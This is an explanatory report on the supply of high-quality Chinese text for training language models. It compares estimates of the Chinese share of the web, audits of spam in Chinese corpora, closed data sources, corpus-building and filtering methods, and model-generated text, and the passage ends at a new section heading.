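# The stock of high-quality Chinese text for training language models

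## How much Chinese text the web holds, and what the percentages measure

Most freely downloadable text is in English or another European language. Since 2023, Chinese researchers and officials have warned that good Chinese text is too scarce for China's own models, and that a model trained mostly on English will reflect Western ways of thinking. Others answer that a model can learn much of what it needs from English and computer code, that developers can use good text more than once, and that new collections keep enlarging the supply. Both sides quote percentages for the Chinese share of the web, which range from about 1% to over 20% and often measure different things.

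The text in dispute is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model slightly. This process repeats trillions of times. An English token is a short word or part of a longer one, while a Chinese token is usually one character or a short string of characters. Each developer makes its own rules for splitting text into tokens, so the number of tokens on the same page varies between models.

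Much of the raw text for training comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected public web pages since 2008 and gives them away. It publishes a new crawl roughly once a month and reports that the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Many training corpora (collections of text prepared for training or research) start from these crawls, so people often treat the Chinese share of Common Crawl as the Chinese share of all available text.

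### Shares of crawled pages

The figure cited most often in Chinese policy writing is 4.8%. For example, *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* (Wang Chuang and Zhi Jiaqi, 2024), an article calling for better AI datasets, gives it as the Chinese share of the "data" in Common Crawl, without naming a crawl. Wang and Zhi work at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry. The figure is almost certainly the percentage of pages whose main language is Chinese, because that is what Common Crawl publishes.

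A program called Compact Language Detector 2 identifies up to three languages on each HTML page, and Common Crawl counts the page under the first (Common Crawl, 2024). It does not run the detector on PDFs or other formats. Each page counts once, whether it has fifty words or fifty thousand.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a newer count in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They read the language tags in Common Crawl's text files, took the first tag as the main language, and got 5.19% for Chinese and 45.14% for English. They don't name the crawl either. The agreement with 4.8% suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is little evidence of anything else because both numbers come from the same crawler.

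Language detectors make mistakes on web text. The announcement of Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set for such detectors, includes a line of Chinese that was mislabelled as Hebrew. The crawler's limited reach probably causes a larger distortion. It obeys site owners who ask robots to stay away, and it spaces out its requests to avoid overloading servers. Common Crawl says that the most important sites tend to be underrepresented as a result.

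Public web crawls also collect little of the large amount of Chinese text that people write in mobile apps. Wang and Zhi describe how more than 900 million Chinese internet users moved to mobile platforms, which then cut their links to the open web to protect their "data moats". Many apps require an account, block outside search engines, or do not open in a browser. Chinese could therefore make up 5% of Common Crawl but a much larger share of everything people write online.

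### Shares of websites

The other commonly cited figure, from W3Techs, is far smaller. W3Techs is a company that surveys which technologies websites use. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists Chinese at 1.3% of websites and English at 49.5% on 15 August 2026. Because these are shares of websites, a restaurant's three-page site counts as much as a newspaper archive with a million articles.

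Wang and Zhi present that count of websites as a measure of text. They write that among the world's websites, English "corpus" makes up 59.8% and Chinese "corpus" only 1.3%. Their word, 语料, means text as training material, and a count of websites can't measure how much of that there is. The next sentence gives their 4.8% figure for Common Crawl without noting that the unit has changed. Later they cite W3Techs for a 70% drop in the "number" of Chinese web pages, from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2024. But the series tracks sites, not pages, and the Chinese share can shrink while the number of Chinese sites grows if the rest of the web grows faster.

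W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) does show the Chinese share falling, from 2.8% in January 2015 to 1.3% in January 2024. It puts English at 52.2% on the later date, so the article's figure of 59.8% was probably out of date when the article appeared.

The 1.3% figure for websites may be wrong. *What languages does the web speak?*, from Dataprovider.com, a company that crawls the web for business data, also counts websites but puts the Chinese share at roughly 10%, about eight times as high.

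W3Techs' most persistent critic is OBDILCI, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, a civil-society group that produces a rival estimate. OBDILCI's *English@Web* says that W3Techs samples only the million most visited sites, looks only at home pages, and assigns each site a single language, usually English if the site offers it. The first two charges conflict with W3Techs' own description of its methods. The company says it samples "many millions of websites" and uses lists of popular sites only for its ranking reports. It also says that its crawler visits a few pages beyond the first in most cases. The third charge is an inference by OBDILCI, but it is well supported, because W3Techs' language shares add up to almost exactly 100% and would exceed that if bilingual sites were counted twice.

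Mislabelling must account for some of the missing Chinese sites. OBDILCI's founder, Pimienta (2024), reports in *Inventaire et comparaisons de toutes les méthodes de mesure des langues* that half the Chinese sites in one of the group's samples were declared as English in their page code. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026) classifies 66.8% of the sites on servers in China as Chinese and 32.8% as English. Some of those English sites surely belong to exporters. Even if all of them were really Chinese, the number of Chinese sites on those servers would rise by about half, and the worldwide share would rise from 1.3% to 1.9% at most, still far below 10%.

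So the choice of sites must explain most of the gap, and later work by OBDILCI, a critic of W3Techs, supports this. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) counts every language version of the million most visited sites, which avoids the problem of counting only one language per site, but Chinese still comes to only 2.77%. OBDILCI attributes the low figure to the sources used to rank the sites, which favour European languages. W3Techs leaves out parked domains, spam and what it calls "throw-away" sites. This may exclude many Chinese sites, though most of them would be unwanted as training text anyway.

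### Estimates for the whole web

The highest estimate in the range comes from OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2022), which gave Chinese 21.60% of web content, ahead of English at 19.60%. The newest edition (2025) puts Chinese at 19.04% and English at 20.08%, with a margin of plus or minus 20% that OBDILCI estimated rather than calculated.

The group estimates these numbers without counting any text. It multiplies the number of speakers of each language in each country by the percentage of that country's people who are online to get the language's share of internet users, which is 17.57% for Chinese. It then adjusts that share up or down using other indicators, such as traffic, subscriptions and the languages that software interfaces support. The resulting share of content is 1.08 times the share of users for Chinese and 1.30 times for English.

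OBDILCI's model assumes that supply follows demand, so that a language's share of web content stays between about half and twice its share of users. OBDILCI uses this assumption to argue against W3Techs, whose figures imply a ratio of content share to user share of 0.08 for Chinese. The assumption is reasonable for many languages, but it makes the model nearly useless for settling this dispute. The warning about scarcity is that Chinese speakers' writing has not reached the open web in proportion to their numbers, and a model that assumes rough proportionality can't test that.

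Better support for a high figure could come from Netsweeper, a web-filtering company that reported in June 2023 that 19.8% of 12 billion pages were in Chinese. Pimienta thinks this could be the best measurement because it counts pages. But the company has never published how it chose the pages or answered his questions, and because its business is blocking unwanted pages, its sample may well contain more spam than a general crawler's.

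| Unit | Chinese share | Basis | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 4.8% | Common Crawl, crawl not named | 2024 | Wang and Zhi |
| Pages | 5.19% | Common Crawl text files, first language tag | 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Pages | 19.8% | 12 billion pages, selection unknown | June 2023 | Netsweeper, in Pimienta |
| Language versions | 2.77% | Million most visited sites | April 2026 | OBDILCI |
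| Websites | 1.3% | Sites that W3Techs judges relevant | August 2026 | W3Techs |
| Websites | about 10% | 99 million sites in 62 countries | January 2023 | Dataprovider.com |
| Modelled content | 19.04% | Connected speakers, adjusted | July 2025 | OBDILCI |

Estimates of the Chinese share of the web differ by a factor of four to eight, whether they count pages or websites. The unit affects the figure, but the sample seems to affect it more. For someone who wants to train a model, the relevant sample is the one they can download, in which about one page in twenty is Chinese.

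Some also claim that Chinese made up less than 1% of the training text for models of GPT-4's class. That figure would reflect a developer's choice of data, not the share of Chinese on the web. It has no traceable source, since OpenAI did not disclose in its GPT-4 technical report how it assembled its data. The claim may come from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, in which OpenAI reported that 93% of the words in the training data were English and 7% were in all other languages combined.

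### From a share to a number of tokens

None of these percentages settles whether there is enough Chinese text. For that one needs an amount, and a rough one is within reach.

Zhang and colleagues put the text of one monthly crawl at about 20 terabytes and the Chinese part at about 1 terabyte. They seem to have got the second number by multiplying the first by 5.19%, which is accurate only if a Chinese page holds as many bytes as the average page. Their figure looks about right when compared with an older corpus, OSCAR-2301, which was also made from Common Crawl's text files. Its Chinese part comes to 1.4 terabytes in 138 million documents, or about 10 kilobytes each. Foppiano (2026) counts 2.1 billion pages in the February 2026 crawl. If 5.19% of them are Chinese, 1 terabyte spread over those 109 million pages is about 9 kilobytes each.

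A Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so 1 terabyte holds at most about 330 billion Chinese characters, and somewhat fewer when the text includes Latin letters, digits and spaces. That is 220 billion tokens at 1.5 characters per token, a plausible ratio for a model built with Chinese in mind, or 330 billion at one character per token. These figures are for uncleaned text, and much of the crawled Chinese is spam.

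Common Crawl fetches many of the same pages in successive crawls, so adding the crawls together counts those pages more than once. Of the 2.1 billion pages in the February crawl, 626 million had addresses that Common Crawl had not fetched before, and Paris and Çelikkanat (2026) report 668 million out of 2.16 billion for May, so about seven pages in ten were repeats. Adding twelve crawls together would give 2.6 trillion Chinese tokens. Counting the first crawl in full and three-tenths of each of the other eleven gives a little under 1 trillion, if new Chinese pages turn up at the same rate as new pages in general.

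Common Crawl's own overlap statistics understate this repetition because they count only exact copies, and they find very few from one crawl to the next. A page with a new date or a different advertisement no longer matches its earlier version, even when the article on it is unchanged. Catching such repeats requires deduplication that also looks for near-copies. New addresses can carry old text too, so even 1 trillion is a high estimate.

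The same reasoning gives a less certain estimate for the whole archive, because it applies proportions from 2026 to a collection that goes back to 2008. Wang and Zhi put the archive at more than 250 billion pages. If 5% of them are Chinese, at about 3,000 characters a page, the Chinese text comes to 25 trillion tokens, counting repeats. If 30% of visits were to new addresses, the total without repeat visits is 7 to 8 trillion.

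A second way to estimate the stock of Chinese text is to multiply the world total by the Chinese share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human text is roughly 300 trillion tokens, and 4.8% of that is about 14 trillion. This is within a factor of two of the first estimate, partly by luck. Epoch's own range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, which puts the Chinese part between 5 trillion and 48 trillion. Using OBDILCI's 19% instead of 4.8% raises the central figure to 57 trillion. Using W3Techs' 1.3%, which is not a suitable share for this calculation, lowers it to 4 trillion.

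Epoch's total also excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on good text several times. Taking 4.8% of that total as the Chinese share assumes that cleaning removes the same proportion of Chinese pages as of pages in other languages. If it removes a larger proportion of Chinese pages, 14 trillion is too high for the open web.

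## The case that good Chinese text is too scarce

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Financial Times reported that analysts saw the lack of good Chinese text as a barrier to building a Chinese equivalent. The analysts said that Plato, an earlier chatbot from the search company Baidu, could not give the birthday of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. This is a poor example because Baidu runs an online encyclopedia with an entry on Ma, so a lack of text probably had little to do with the failure.

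Language Log's blog post *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI* quotes both the newspaper and a more serious version of the complaint. Xiao Fang, a reporter for the business news outlet Jiemian, blamed companies such as Baidu and ByteDance for rewarding whatever kept people on their apps instead of putting books and literature online. Each platform then closed itself off to keep its users. ChinaTalk translated Xiao's article in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, where its editor, Jordan Schneider, added his hunch that the quality of writing in a language would not end up deciding how good its models were.

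Li, Feng and Huang (2025) write in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* ("Breaking through the 'data bottleneck' of large AI models"), published in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that Chinese corpora fall short in both quantity and quality, and that there is about eight times as much English material. They don't explain where that figure comes from, but it is close to the ratio of English to Chinese pages in Common Crawl, which Zhang and colleagues put at 8.7. Good datasets are expensive to build, and the open Chinese ones draw on few sources and are rarely updated. Companies are often unsure who owns the text they have gathered, so they avoid the legal risk of publishing it, and each collects its own.

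Li and colleagues also argue that a model that learns from English text will inevitably fit mainstream Western values better, which matters because Chinese developers fall back on foreign datasets. Zhao Yanjun, who runs a consumer AI business at the speech-technology company iFlytek, made a milder version of the argument to the news site Huanqiu. He said that models trained on English for a long time misinterpret Chinese ways of thinking, and that understanding concepts from traditional medicine such as 上火 (excess internal heat) and 湿气 (dampness) requires Chinese context. High scores in mathematics or programming would not answer this objection, because a model could achieve them and still explain these concepts badly.

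Warnings of a shortage became more prominent in 2026. On 5 July, the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily gave a full page to Chinese language data (Chen, 2026, *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*). A month later, The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) reported that Chinese experts increasingly think the shortage could limit the country as much as the lack of advanced chips does. Zhang Xianghong, a member of China's national data advisory committee, told a conference that the supply of public text is weakening while private and specialist data remains inaccessible. He thinks this leaves Chinese models with similar abilities (Huanqiu, *张向宏:大力发展数据工厂 为人工智能提供充足“燃料”*). Some of those giving these warnings also promote their own remedies, with Li and colleagues calling for a national corpus platform and Zhang for what he calls data factories.

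These statements combine three claims, that there is little Chinese text, that the text on the open web is poor, and that the owners of the good text keep it from developers. The claim about quantity is the weakest. Li and colleagues illustrate the growth in demand with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its first large language model on about 2 trillion tokens, its second on 8.1 trillion and its third on 14.8 trillion. But the central estimate for the stock of Chinese text, 14 trillion tokens, is nearly the size of that third training set, which covered many languages. If Chinese text is too scarce for models of this size, it must be because much of it is unusable or unobtainable.

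### How dirty the open Chinese web is

Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, Alibaba and two other institutions audited the open text in detail. Two problems with OpenAI's products helped prompt the work. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in the model's vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex reported Chinese gambling phrases in the middle of their code.

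The audit uses the first of these accidents to measure how polluted a corpus is. The program that builds a model's vocabulary starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so a phrase that occurs often enough becomes a single token. Zhang and colleagues build a vocabulary from a small sample of a corpus and count how often each token occurs. They then look up each token with a search engine and pass the results to a language model they trained on experts' labels. The model classifies the token as normal or as one of five kinds of pollution: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and "anomalous" fragments. The corpus's pollution ratio is the sum of the polluted tokens' frequencies.

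The search step is needed because many of the phrases look innocent. 老司机 means "old driver" but is also slang for someone who shares pornography. 菲律宾 (the Philippines) and 申博 (to apply for a PhD) are harmless separately but together name a gambling brand.

In the researchers' own checks, the classifier agreed with the experts on 97.32% of the tokens held back for testing, and a 0.25% sample reproduced the category shares of the full text with a relative error of 4.25%. For Common Crawl, the researchers sampled 1% of the Chinese text in each February crawl, or about 10 gigabytes a year. The table gives the polluted share of the tokens they counted.

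| February crawl | All pollution | Adult content | Gambling | Online video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35% | 24.73% | 5.31% | 3.93% |
| 2022 | 61.87% | 54.53% | 1.05% | 4.75% |
| 2023 | 62.90% | 55.86% | 0.54% | 4.89% |
| 2024 | 34.83% | 28.01% | 1.48% | 3.86% |
| 2025 | 38.01% | 30.53% | 0.74% | 5.05% |
| 2026 | 79.52% | 68.72% | 0.21% | 8.39% |

The full series rises sharply, falls back and rises sharply again, so quoting only 2021, 2025 and 2026 makes the web look as if it is steadily getting worse. Adult content accounts for most of the change. Gambling content shrank, which Zhang and colleagues link to tougher enforcement against cross-border gambling.

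The share of Chinese text that is spam is probably well below the 2026 figure of 79.52%, because the audit counts only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most Chinese words have one or two, so ordinary prose produces few such tokens, while a page that repeats a long advertising phrase produces many. If spam contains five times as many of these tokens per character as ordinary writing does, 79.52% of the tokens would correspond to about 44% of the text. At ten times, it would be about 28%. These multiples are guesses, since the audit does not report how many documents are polluted.

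The definition of pollution is also broad enough to include the phrase "watch online" and the name of Honor of Kings, a popular mobile game. This matters less, because adult content and gambling alone come to 68.93% in 2026.

With only one crawl a year, it is hard to tell whether the Chinese web changed or the crawler reached different pages. OSCAR, which also comes from Common Crawl, has a pollution ratio of 83.38%, higher than that of any of the six crawls in the table, so different parts of the same archive evidently vary a lot.

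There is no equivalent figure for English, so the audit can't show that the Chinese web is more polluted than the English one. The researchers made a small comparison and found 76,404 polluted tokens in a Chinese vocabulary of 150,000, but only 413 in an English vocabulary of the same size. They warn against reading this as evidence of a cleaner English web, because English spam phrases usually run over several words, while the method tends to pick up single words or fragments of web addresses.

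OSCAR is the worst of the 11 open corpora in the audit. The Chinese part of mC4, a multilingual corpus from Google, comes next at 25.41%, nearly all of it gambling. The ratios then drop to 4.95% for HPLT, 3.36% for CulturaX, 2.35% for ChineseWebText and 2.02% for ROOTS. WanJuan, MAP-CC, SkyPile and CCI3 are all between 0.5% and 0.8%, and WuDao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is the cleanest at 0.50%. The audited part of MAP-CC comes from Common Crawl, as OSCAR does, but its ratio is only 0.69%, so dirty raw material can evidently yield a fairly clean corpus.

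Cleaning takes effort and also shrinks the dataset. ChineseWebText, also made from Common Crawl, holds 1.42 terabytes in its full version. A stricter version keeps only documents that a quality model scored above 90. This cuts the pollution ratio from 2.35% to 0.50% but leaves only 600 gigabytes. Since the full version was already fairly clean, most of the discarded text was probably mediocre writing rather than spam. The amount of good Chinese text on the web therefore depends heavily on where a developer sets the quality threshold.

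Cleaning must also be continual, because spammers keep changing their wording and a list of banned phrases soon becomes outdated. Across the 11 corpora, the audit found 106,671 different polluted tokens, 96% of which appear in only one corpus.

Filtering also can't add text that nobody published. The consultancy Sinolytics points out that Party ideology prevails in the Chinese press and public debate, which narrows the range of views in any corpus built from them.

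### Text that developers cannot get

The largest closed collections belong to app companies. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, also hosts articles by newspapers, companies and private writers. Douyin is ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. Neither company shares its app's data with outside developers, according to The Next Web. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), an essay on an American political site, attributes this to worries about intellectual property and competition.

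Tencent and ByteDance can still train their own models on what their users write, as Sinolytics notes, so the loss mainly affects start-ups and other companies without a social network. The quality of the hidden text is also unclear. Much of the text on any social platform is comments and chat, though articles on WeChat may be excellent. Xiao's article repeated a joke about bad data, in which Baidu's Plato had learned to talk from the comment section of Weibo, a microblogging site.

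Public records have also become harder to use. China's Supreme People's Court put 23 million rulings online in 2020 and only 3 million in 2023, according to HotAir. Sinolytics reported in September 2024 that the authorities had since limited court documents to people within the judicial system, and that health data remained highly restricted. Losing the rulings is serious for a model meant to give legal advice in China, but minor for pretraining in general. If a ruling runs to 3,000 characters, which is a guess, the 20 million missing rulings would make up about 40 billion tokens a year, or 0.3% of the central estimate for all Chinese text.

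Local governments hold a lot more text but seldom release it. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, used case studies of Chinese local authorities to find out why. They describe officials who do not understand what a corpus is for, have no incentive to share one, lack the skills to build one, or fear being blamed if sensitive material gets out. Each problem worsens the next, so ordering officials to release the text would not be enough.

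Books, journals and archives are the most clearly high-quality part of the hidden stock. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, has urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects. But some publishers are trying to keep their books out of training data. Huaxia Publishing House, for example, printed a notice in a new translation forbidding its use for AI training and threatening violators with legal action. The Next Web contrasts this with the American company Anthropic, which bought millions of printed books and destroyed them in order to scan them. This suggests that money is part of the obstacle to using printed books, at least where the law allows such scanning.

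A government can relieve a shortage with these causes more easily than a shortage of chips. This may be why the analysts in Chen's report call language data a "more winnable" arena for China even though they acknowledge the scarcity.

### What a binding shortage would predict

The shortage limits developers if more good Chinese text would make Chinese models noticeably better and there is no cheap substitute for it. Spam on the open web shows only that developers must pay for cleaning and throw a lot of text away, and they might still have enough left.

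The direct test would be to train two models with the same computing power and give one of them extra high-quality Chinese text in place of English or code. If a shortage of such text is holding models back, that model should perform clearly better, at least on Chinese tasks. Li and colleagues report no such experiment. Zhang and colleagues audit text but train no language models on it, so they don't measure how much the pollution harms performance.

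If a shortage of good Chinese text is limiting models, it should also affect some subjects more than others. Chinese developers can train on English text and code too, so their models should struggle most with Chinese law, history and medicine, and much less with mathematics or programming. American companies use the same open Chinese web and have no better access to WeChat, so their models should have similar trouble with Chinese subjects.

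This makes the overall gap between the two countries a poor test. BOFIT (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind the leading American ones. The Next Web says that the data shortage explains part of the gap, but it gives no evidence that would separate the effect of text from other causes. Lack of money is an obvious alternative explanation, since a developer that can't pay for a larger training run would lag however much Chinese text it had. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

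If closed platforms hold the text that matters most, Tencent and ByteDance should have a clear lead over Chinese companies that own no such platform. Yet when Li and colleagues describe the rise of Chinese models, they single out DeepSeek, which has no social network. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about closed platforms, but it is not conclusive, because DeepSeek is known largely for reasoning and code, and a comparison on specifically Chinese subjects could come out differently.

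Zhang Xianghong's remark about models with similar abilities is also a prediction of this kind. Developers who all train on the same public text should get similar models. But they would also get them by copying each other's methods and aiming at the same benchmarks, so the similarity he describes is weak evidence of scarcity.

Prices might be more informative. The Next Web says that Chinese developers already pay more per useful token than Western ones, but gives no figures. Huanqiu reports that labelling Chinese data used to cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as labelling English, because Chinese is more ambiguous and depends more on context. But labels are mostly used in later stages of training, and pretraining needs only the text. A steep rise in the price of licensing Chinese books and journals would be better evidence that developers are running short of text.

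## Corpora built to enlarge the supply

Researchers began building large Chinese corpora before the warnings of 2023. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built WuDaoCorpora for pretraining, alongside its large Wu Dao models. According to the AI news site Synced (2021), Tang Jie of Tsinghua University led the first Wu Dao project, with more than 100 scientists from several universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

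The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (2022) says it started with 100 terabytes of raw web pages. It rated the pages by how much of each was text and whether the underlying code was intact, and collected the better ones. It then applied more than 20 cleaning rules, taking particular care to remove private information, and labelled the documents by subject. Partner institutions supplied some of the text.

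BAAI puts the full corpus at over 5 terabytes, while Zhang and colleagues and PaddleNLP's documentation page *WuDaoCorpus2.0 Base Corpus* put it at 3 terabytes. BAAI released only 200 gigabytes of it. At 1.5 characters per token, that is about 45 billion tokens, or roughly 2% of what DeepSeek used for its first large language model.

### Choosing from the same pages

*ChineseWebText* (2023) gives a more exact account of what cleaning removes. Its builders took nine Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2023, removed duplicates and kept the Chinese pages, which came to 3,835 gigabytes. Extracting the plain text and dropping short documents left 2,991 gigabytes. The next step removed 1,423 gigabytes, nearly half of what remained, by dropping documents in traditional characters and those in which fewer than 30% of the characters were Chinese. Rules against sensitive words and internal repetition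 brought the total down to 1,421 gigabytes.

The step that removed the most text probably discarded much that was usable. The builders wanted a corpus in simplified characters, so they removed text in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Software can convert one script to the other, and BAAI later did this for another corpus, CCI4.0.

The stricter 600-gigabyte version is roughly the top 40% by quality score. Three human judges accepted 90% of the texts sampled from it, a figure that Zhang and colleagues mistakenly report as its minimum score. The judges accepted 94% when the builders kept only the top quarter of the corpus and 85% when they kept the top 45%.

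Later corpora took most of their text from earlier ones. *CCI3.0-HQ* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) selected 500 gigabytes from CCI3.0, a BAAI collection of Chinese news, blogs and social media. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) pooled WuDaoCorpora and four other open corpora and kept 200 billion tokens, then widened the pool and kept 420 billion. A few months later, *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined more than ten open corpora into 5.2 terabytes of Chinese text.

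| Corpus | Size | Source | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuDaoCorpora | 3 or 5 TB; 200 GB released | 100 TB of raw pages, plus partners' text | 3–5%; 0.2% released |
| ChineseWebText | 1,421 GB; stricter version 600 GB | 3,835 GB of Chinese text from Common Crawl | 37%; 16% |
| CCI3.0-HQ | 500 GB | CCI3.0, about 1 TB | About half by size |
| OpenCSG, filtered web text | 200 billion tokens; second version 420 billion | Open Chinese corpora | 17.5% of the pool scored above the cut-off |
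| CCI4.0, Chinese part | 5.2 TB | More than ten open Chinese and multilingual corpora | Not reported |

The low share for WuDaoCorpora exaggerates the waste, because raw web pages contain a lot of layout code as well as writing.

CCI4.0 is much larger than its Chinese part, which comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, assuming 1.5 characters per token. Liu and colleagues give the total as 35 terabytes in one place and 35 trillion tokens in another. The second figure is probably a mistake, because they describe Nemotron-CC, the source of the English web text, as 22 terabytes and 10.4 trillion tokens. At that ratio, 35 terabytes would hold about 17 trillion tokens.

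The corpora in the table overlap, so adding up the rows would count many pages several times. CCI4.0, for example, draws on WuDaoCorpora, three earlier CCI releases, and *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), a successor to ChineseWebText with more detailed labels. Some companies also share text. Liu and colleagues thank 14 institutions for providing Chinese data, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Meituan and Moonshot AI, but not Tencent or ByteDance.

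HPLT 3.0, a multilingual corpus from a European research project, is the largest open collection of Chinese text that Zhang and colleagues audited. It draws on Common Crawl and Internet Archive data from 2012 to 2024 and has 2.97 trillion tokens of simplified Chinese. It is less clean than most of the corpora built in China. Allowing for overlap, the open corpora together probably contain between 1 and 4 trillion Chinese tokens, compared with the central estimate of 14 trillion for the whole stock.

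Nearly all of the text in these corpora was already on the open web. WanJuan, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a partial exception because it adds books, patents, textbooks and exam questions to web pages. MAP-CC also includes books and papers. CCI4.0 excludes Chinese documents longer than 20,000 characters, which rules out most books unless someone splits them first.

### How a model grades pages

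Builders of Chinese corpora increasingly use language models to determine which text counts as high quality. For CCI3.0-HQ, BAAI first cleaned the data in the usual way, excluding unsafe and adult sites, extracting the text, removing near-duplicates, and applying simple rules and a basic quality classifier.

Wang and colleagues then had Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a large model from Alibaba, grade the educational value of 145,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. People and GPT-4 checked some of the grades and agreed with more than 80% of them. Grading every page this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the large model's grades. The classifier has about 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with the large model's 72 billion. They ran it on about 1.5 billion pages, which took 9,700 hours of processor time, and used a score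 of 3 as the cut-off.

Yu and colleagues used a similar scale and published the instructions they gave the model. A page earns a 3 if it suits teaching and introduces ideas from a school curriculum, or gives useful practical information, even if it is incomplete. A good short story could easily fail to meet this standard.

The small classifier misses most of the good pages, meaning those labeled 3 or higher. In a test on about 14,000 pages, 86% of the pages it selected were good, but it found only 38% of all the good pages. A classifier built for English web pages found 2%. The published scores imply that about 18% of the test pages were good and that the small classifier would keep about 8% of the test pages. A better classifier could therefore roughly double the amount of text that passes, without adding pages or lowering the standard.

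That 8% is hard to reconcile with a filtered corpus half the size of the original. If CCI3.0 held 1.5 billion pages in 1 terabyte, the average page would have only about 220 characters. The researchers probably scored a larger collection than the terabyte that BAAI released, in which case they discarded much more than half.

To test the filter, Wang and colleagues trained models of 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They tested the models without worked examples on ten benchmarks, eight in English and two in Chinese (C-Eval and CMMLU). When all the training text was Chinese, the model trained on CCI3.0-HQ averaged 0.350, against 0.326 for unfiltered CCI3.0, 0.330 for SkyPile and 0.324 for WanJuan. On the two Chinese benchmarks, filtering raised the average from 0.295 to 0.329. In a second experiment, where the training text was 60% English, 30% Chinese and 10%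 code, filtering raised the Chinese average from 0.285 to 0.303.

These gains are modest. Both Chinese benchmarks offer four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 0.25. Their exam-style questions also suit a filter that selects teaching material.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of having less text after filtering. CCI3.0-HQ holds about 110 billion tokens, so training a model on 100 billion did not exhaust it. A developer who wants several trillion Chinese tokens would have to repeat the corpus many times or include lower-quality pages, and Wang and colleagues did not compare those options.

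Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that the grades reflect how useful the text is for training. They sorted their Chinese text into 20 quality bands and trained a separate model on each. The models' scores on the Chinese benchmarks rose steadily from the worst band to the best.

Liu and colleagues' test of CCI4.0 as a whole is less informative about Chinese. A small model trained on it averaged 28.30 out of 100 on the Chinese benchmarks, while one trained on CCI3.0-HQ averaged 32.41. The obvious reason is that only about a fifth of CCI4.0 is Chinese, so the lower score doesn't show that its Chinese text is worse. A model trained on the English corpus Nemotron-CC alone averaged 27.29. Liu and colleagues write that CCI4.0 significantly beats Nemotron-CC on both Chinese benchmarks, but the model trained on CCI4.0 scored slightly lower on C-Eval, 27.67 against 27.74.

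### Text written by models

A developer who runs out of good pages can have a model write more. Yu and colleagues did this for Cosmopedia-chinese, the synthetic part of the OpenCSG corpus. They started from 5.6 million entries from Baidu's online encyclopedia, 1 million questions and answers from the site Zhihu, and 2 million entries from technical blogs. They decided against ordinary web pages because they found too many advertisements and too little knowledge in them.

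They gave a model one of these texts at a time and asked it to write something new on a related subject, such as a textbook unit, a how-to guide or a children's story. The first models they tried wrote outlines instead of full chapters, so they switched to a 9-billion-parameter model designed for long answers. It produced 20 million texts, of which 15 million remained after deduplication. At around 3,000 characters each, these total about 30 billion tokens.

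A 2-billion-parameter model trained for two passes over the synthetic texts scored only slightly higher on C-Eval and CMMLU than one trained on a random sample of unfiltered text. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the texts' repetitive style and excess formatting code. Human evaluators found the first model's answers well organised and full of knowledge, so the synthetic texts may have taught it more about how to write an explanation than about the subject matter.

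The filtered web text did better in the same experiment. A model trained on the first version clearly outperformed the baseline, but only after a sudden jump at about 45,000 training steps, or 47 billion tokens. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how reliable that jump is. Yu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the larger second version, but wrote that they were "sure" it would work much better.

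CCI4.0 includes more than 400 billion tokens of a different kind of synthetic text. A model divides a document into segments, summarises them, and turns the summaries into a line of reasoning and a question that the document answers. In a comparison using 10 billion training tokens, adding this material raised the Chinese average from 27.23 to 27.69 and lowered the English average from 32.99 to 32.75. Both changes are small enough to be noise. In a separate test, the material did help a small model tell correct from incorrect reasoning.

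These are small models, and text from a stronger model might help more. But both methods still need good human text to start from. A synthetic chapter can rephrase an encyclopedia entry and add information the generating model learned in training, but it can't recover the contents of a court ruling or a regional history that no model was trained on.

### Official programmes

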